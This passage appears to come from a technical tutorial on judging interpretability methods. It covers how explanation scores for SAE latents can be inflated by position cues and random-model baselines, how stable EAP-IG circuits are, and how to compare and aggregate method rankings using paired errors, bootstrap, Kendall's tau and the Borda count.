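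Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the reconstruction puts highlights in the wrong positions in the non-activating texts, the rule's advantage could be much smaller. With random positions in those texts, the rule scores 0.880 and no longer wins significantly more runs. But a second rule only counts highlights, so their positions don't affect it. It scores 0.969 because non-activating texts have 3.6 highlights on average and activating texts have 1.9.

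Simulation has a different weakness. Chen splits the correlation between true and predicted activations into two parts:

$$r = c_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-A)(1-P)} + c_{\text{between}}\sqrt{AP}$$

Here $c_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between deviations from each text's average, and $c_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the averages themselves. $A$ is the share of variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $P$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that gives every token in a text the same value has $P = 1$, so the first term is zero and the simulator can score as high as $\sqrt{A}$.

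On the texts that Bills and colleagues used, $\sqrt{A}$ averages 0.288 over 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's simulation score of 0.160. In these data, each neuron's five top-activating texts come first, and a rule that predicts activity on only those five texts gets a score of 0.227. GPT-4 didn't have access to this order. A simulator can therefore beat GPT-4's score without identifying a single active token, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 got its own score that way.

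The choice of scoring metric also affects comparisons between simulators. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Jev beats GPT-4 on the usual Pearson correlation (0.197 to 0.160), but GPT-4 is slightly ahead on rank correlation (0.083 to 0.074, p = 0.051). Most of Jev's Pearson lead, 0.027 of the 0.037, comes from predicting which texts are active rather than which tokens.

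To check whether a scorer uses the explanations, Chen shuffled them so that each feature was tested with another feature's explanation. Chen did this on the original texts and on new ones, which were cut at random points so that the position of the peak activation was no longer predictable.

| Scorer and texts | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, original texts for 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
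| Jev, new texts for 49 latents | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, new texts for 49 latents | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both scorers clearly depend on the explanation. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's cropped texts depends on it much less. It scores 0.526 on new latents, and the same kind of model trained without explanations scores 0.438.

Chen did not find that the position cue changes the ranking of latents. Jev's average score on the same 49 latents is 0.478 on the cropped texts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.73. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial data it detected reordering only when the cue had more than half the weight. Two explanations scored on the same test items also share the cue, so it should not favour either one much. Comparing scores from two pipelines is riskier, since one pipeline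 may contain a stronger cue than the other.

### Explaining inputs or outputs

Except for intervention, all the scores test whether an explanation predicts when a feature fires. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that this leaves out the feature's effects. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. "Fires on full stops" would be an equally good explanation in both cases.

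*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) evaluated GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with an observational test and an intervention test. The observational test checks whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model processes the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. A neuron can therefore have a high simulation score without being a useful place to intervene. These results may not carry over to SAE latents, because the study tested individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

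Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores suggest that some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One latent in Gemma-2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across latents in the same layer, fuzzing and intervention scores have a slight negative correlation. However, fuzzing scores use explanations written from activating texts, while intervention scores use explanations written from changes in the model's output. The correlation is therefore better evidence about the latents than about how the two scores would rank the same explanations.

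Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, test how well each description captures both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. They compare the usual method, which describes a feature from its top-activating texts, with two methods that start from its effect on the output. Combinations of all three do best on both tests. The output-based descriptions are often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, but can also complement them. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the latents that steered well were those with high output scores.

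### Explanations of a random transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomized. They tried several randomization methods and a wide range of model sizes. In many of these settings, the SAEs' explanation and reconstruction scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models.

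This control differs from randomizing the SAE. When Paulo and colleagues applied a random SAE to a trained model, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, close to chance, compared with 0.76 for the trained SAE. Explanation scores can therefore show that an SAE is untrained even if they fail to show that the model is.

High-scoring explanations may be correct even when the transformer is random. Such a transformer still preserves much of the information about which words it received, as the untrained networks in the probing experiments did. An SAE trained on it could have latents that fire on particular words, and "fires on the word 'bank'" would then be an accurate explanation. The score may therefore be a reasonable measure of explanations, but a high average isn't evidence that an SAE's latents represent anything the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons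 with randomized models and more specific measures of how abstract the latents are.

### Matching the score to the use

Detection is best for finding texts about a concept, provided the non-activating texts include near misses. Fuzzing is more direct for highlighting the relevant words. Simulation is worth its cost mainly when activation strength matters. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama-3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Embedding costs about $50, so it is useful for discarding the worst explanations before a more careful test.

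Someone who plans to steer with a latent should use intervention scoring or another output test.

Average detection scores are the most defensible of these options for comparing SAEs, provided every SAE is tested with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, and on several draws of texts. Shuffled explanations should be scored on the same items. To support a claim that an SAE reveals what a model has learned, the comparison also needs an SAE trained on a randomized copy of that model.

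## Checking that a ranking holds before reporting it

A ranking is easier to trust if the researcher has already tried to overturn it. The same procedure works for circuits, probes, SAEs and explanations.

1. **State the claim that the ranking is to support.** "EAP-IG is better than EAP" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges, EAP-IG's circuits match the model's choice of name on IOI more closely than EAP's do.
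2. **Choose the metric that tests the claim, before seeing any results.** This claim calls for the distance between the circuit's logit difference and the model's at 1% of the edges. CPR would reward overshoot, and CMD would mostly reflect much larger circuits.
3. **Score every method under the same ablation, prompts and size budget.** Settings inside the search can differ, since plain EAP can't use KL divergence, but each method should get the same amount of tuning on prompts outside the test set.
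4. **Repeat over seeds and resampled prompts.**
5. **Vary the choices that the claim leaves open.** The example fixes the model and the size but not the ablation or the prompt templates, so the order should survive changes to both. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices for circuits: the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording, seed and level of detail. Trying two options for each takes 256 runs per method in full, or nine if only one choice changes at a time.
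6. **Report the order with its exceptions.**

### Measuring how far two orders agree

Step 5 produces several orders of the same methods. Kendall's tau compares two orders by counting pairs of methods:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods, $C$ is the number of pairs that both orders rank the same way, and $D$ is the number that they rank in opposite ways. Identical orders give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Spearman's rho instead uses $d_i$, the number of places that method $i$ moves:

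$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Both formulas assume no ties. In the ACDC comparison described earlier, ACDC ranks first, subnetwork probing second and HISP third on all three language tasks when the search uses KL divergence. The table compares that order with the order under each task's own measure.

| Task | Order under the task measure | $C$ | $D$ | $\tau$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
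| Docstring | ACDC, subnetwork probing, HISP | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Greater-than | Subnetwork probing, HISP, ACDC | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| IOI | HISP, subnetwork probing, ACDC | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The tau of 1 for Docstring is weak evidence of a stable ranking, because three methods have only six possible orders and two random orders would match one time in six. With five methods, they would match one time in 120.

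Neither coefficient accounts for the size of the gaps between scores, so a swap between CMDs of 0.02 and 0.03 counts as much as ACDC's collapse on the greater-than task. It helps to treat methods as tied when their scores differ by less than the noise, such as the minimum reliable difference for an SAE metric.

When only the best method matters, it also helps to check how often the same one comes first across training seeds. On nine of the 34 metrics in Chanin's audit, a different one of the four Matryoshka variants came first with each of the three seeds. The winners on those nine metrics look like luck, because equally good variants would produce this result on 3/8 of metrics, or about ten of the 27 that didn't reliably separate the variants.

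### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Suppose two circuits score 0.90 and 0.88 on the same prompts, each with a standard error of 0.015. Their 95% intervals run from 0.871 to 0.929 and from 0.851 to 0.909. The overlap makes it tempting to call this a tie. But some prompts are hard for both circuits, and that shared variation widens both intervals even though it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

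$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on individual prompts. If $r = 0.9$, the standard error is 0.0067 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.007 to 0.033, so the lead is probably real. If $r = 0$, the standard error is 0.021 and the interval includes zero.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test whether two scores differ, even when the scores come from different prompts. With equal standard errors, separate 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, correctly states that intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but intervals that overlap don't rule one out.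 In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 84% intervals came closest to reproducing a test at the 5% level. No single level works for paired scores, because the right one depends on $r$. For the same reason, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, a leaderboard generally can't give each model one error bar that works for every comparison.

Miller's formula applies to plain averages. CMD and the ratio-of-means version of faithfulness are more complicated, and for these a paired bootstrap is more convenient:

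1. Draw $n$ prompts with replacement from the $n$ test prompts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Score both methods on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Once the model's and circuits' outputs on every prompt are on disk, this needs no further model runs.

The draws should use independent units. If a test set has 30 templates with 100 sets of names each, the researcher should resample whole templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for the same reason. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions, the standard error tripled on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, but rose by only 10% on another. Resampling cannot show whether a result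 from a single template holds for other templates.

This bootstrap also keeps the circuits fixed, so it compares two circuits rather than the methods that found them. To compare the methods, a researcher has to resample the discovery prompts as well and rerun both searches on each draw. The reruns take little compute for EAP and a lot for ACDC, but even ten would reveal a large instability.

Testing many pairs creates false positives. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% significance level by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 is a simple, cautious correction.

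### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reran EAP-IG many times on changed data, using the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

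The first two columns of numbers are published averages. The last two average only the five model-task combinations that all three rows share, because the subject-verb prompts weren't rephrased.

| Change to the data | Jaccard | Circuit error | Jaccard, shared cases | Circuit error, shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
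| Rephrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The missing task accounts for almost all of the apparent halving of circuit error when prompts are rephrased rather than new.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than replacing them does. On IOI in Llama-3.2 1B, the circuit error is 0.66 in the bootstrap and 0.15 with new prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise, but new prompts bring sampling noise too. The gap is wide enough to suggest that something else differed between the runs, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

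Some changes to EAP-IG's settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, summing the edge scores and using mean ablation returned 28 edges, while taking the median and using corrupted activations returned 10. The two circuits share three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their circuit errors are 0.19 and 0.20. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since the index would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the same two changes did not alter the 20-edge circuit, but switching to EAP-IG-activations gave a five-edge circuit that shares one edge with it and has nearly the same error.

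The choice of edges is still far from random. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appear. Few of these appear consistently. The published list has four edges that appear in more than 80% of the circuits, although the caption of an accompanying figure gives the number as seven.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose requiring a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples to call a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations passes, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It scores 1.00, but its circuit appears to be a single edge, so the threshold needs to be paired with a faithfulness requirement. Several of the unstable circuits also perform poorly, with errors near 0.7 on IOI in both Llama models, so they are weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would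 be. GPT-2 small on IOI is a better test, with a Jaccard index of 0.67 and an error of 0.11.

A ranking of methods can be stable even when the circuits they find are not. Many of the circuits that share few edges have almost the same error, so a ranking by behaviour could stay the same when the circuits change, while a ranking by recovered edges is much more likely to change. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of prompts had Jaccard indices of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90.

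*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability, with a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs on image models. But its 40 seeds seem to change only the method's random deletions, not the images, so this isn't the same test as resampling the data.

### When one method dominates

When several metrics bear on the same claim, one method dominates another if it is better on every one of them. It then also ranks higher on any weighted average of those metrics with positive weights.

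On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, for instance, EAP dominates EAP-IG-activations, with a lower CMD (0.09 against 0.13) and a higher CPR (1.00 against 0.79). It doesn't dominate EAP-IG-inputs or NAP-IG, which have higher CPRs but worse CMDs. If the claim is only about matching the model, CPR is irrelevant and EAP ranks first of the four on CMD. A researcher could make one method dominate another by dropping metrics after seeing the results, which is a good reason to fix the list of metrics in step 2.

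One method is less likely to dominate another when they are compared on many metrics. If two methods are equally good and the $m$ metrics are independent, the chance that one of the methods scores better on every metric is $2^{1-m}$, or 1 in 16 for five metrics.

When no method dominates all the others, a paper can list the methods that no other method dominates, with the metrics on which each one leads and by how much. "A is clearly better than B on two metrics and indistinguishable from it on three" is more useful than a count of wins. If readers need a single winner, the paper should state the weights it used and the weight at which the order changes, as one can for cause and isolation scores.

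### Combining tasks into one ranking

A method can also lead on some tasks and trail on others. Averaging the scores is the usual solution, but it gives the most influence to the task with the widest spread of scores. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three invented systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
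|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

The order is A, B, C by total score, mainly because of task 3, but it reverses under total rank, a rule called the Borda count.

In principle, Colombo and colleagues prefer the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the individual tasks' rankings on the fewest pairs. It is impractical to compute for many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count. Comparisons of interpretability methods rarely need this approximation. With seven methods, for example, a computer can check all 5,040 possible orders.

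They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to ruin the final ranking when they averaged scores, compared with 10 or 11 when they used their two-stage Borda count. The simulation somewhat favors the Borda count, because the reversed tasks could have a wider spread of scores than the intact ones.

Ranks discard the margins between scores, which matter when the scores share a scale, as they do across all of MIB's CMD columns. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP in more of those columns but has a worse mean because of two large failures. The mean is the better measure for someone to whom such failures would matter.

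No rule based on ranks avoids every problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting, to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No rule that uses only the order on each task can satisfy all these conditions for every possible set of orders:

- No single task always decides the result.
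- If every task puts X above Y, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The last condition fails in their example with nine tasks, where adding model D changes the result for A and B.

| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

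Without D, A and B tie with 10 head-to-head wins each. With D, B has 19 and A has 16 (the paper prints 17), although A still beats B on six of the nine tasks. Adding several weak variants of one method to a comparison could therefore change which other method leads. Comparing only pairs of methods doesn't settle the ranking either, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Rankings by average score can also change when some tasks are given less weight. Zhang and Hardt produced this effect by adding random label noise to tasks, which shrinks the differences between models without changing their order on any task. They searched for the noise levels that would change the final ranking most. Across seven language and vision benchmarks that rank models by average score, the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the easier it was to change the final ranking, with a correlation of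 0.96. That figure seems to include artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which would raise it.

Tau here is the share of pairs that swap order, so 0 means no change. In the worst case it was 0.11 for GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, and 0.54 for the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard. On the usual scale, where 1 means no change, these are 0.78 and −0.08, so the leaderboard's worst-case order had essentially no relation to the original. These changes were chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, and ordinary changes would disrupt it less.

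Weights have the same effect on rankings of interpretability methods, although none of these benchmarks ranks such methods. When tasks rank methods differently, researchers should check whether their overall ranking holds when they leave out each task, and each competing method, in turn.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the metric test the stated claim? | Treating a method that promotes the answer as one that explains the model |
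| Do all methods have the same scoring ablation, prompts and size budget? | Mistaking a difference in test conditions for a difference between methods |
| Did one method optimize the score during its search? | Mistaking better optimization for better recovery |
| Does the paper include random or untrained baselines? | Crediting a method for a score that requires nothing the model learned |
| Is there an interval for the paired difference, with related prompts grouped? | Accepting a lead that is noise, or dismissing a real one because separate intervals overlap |
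| Did the researchers repeat the search or training? | Judging a method by one lucky circuit, probe or SAE |
| Does the order hold for other reasonable settings, templates and models? | Generalizing from a single setup |
| Are the scores for each task and metric available? | Missing that a few columns or an arbitrary weighting decided the winner |
| Did the researchers choose the metrics and the aggregation rule in advance? | Accepting a winner that depends on selective reporting |
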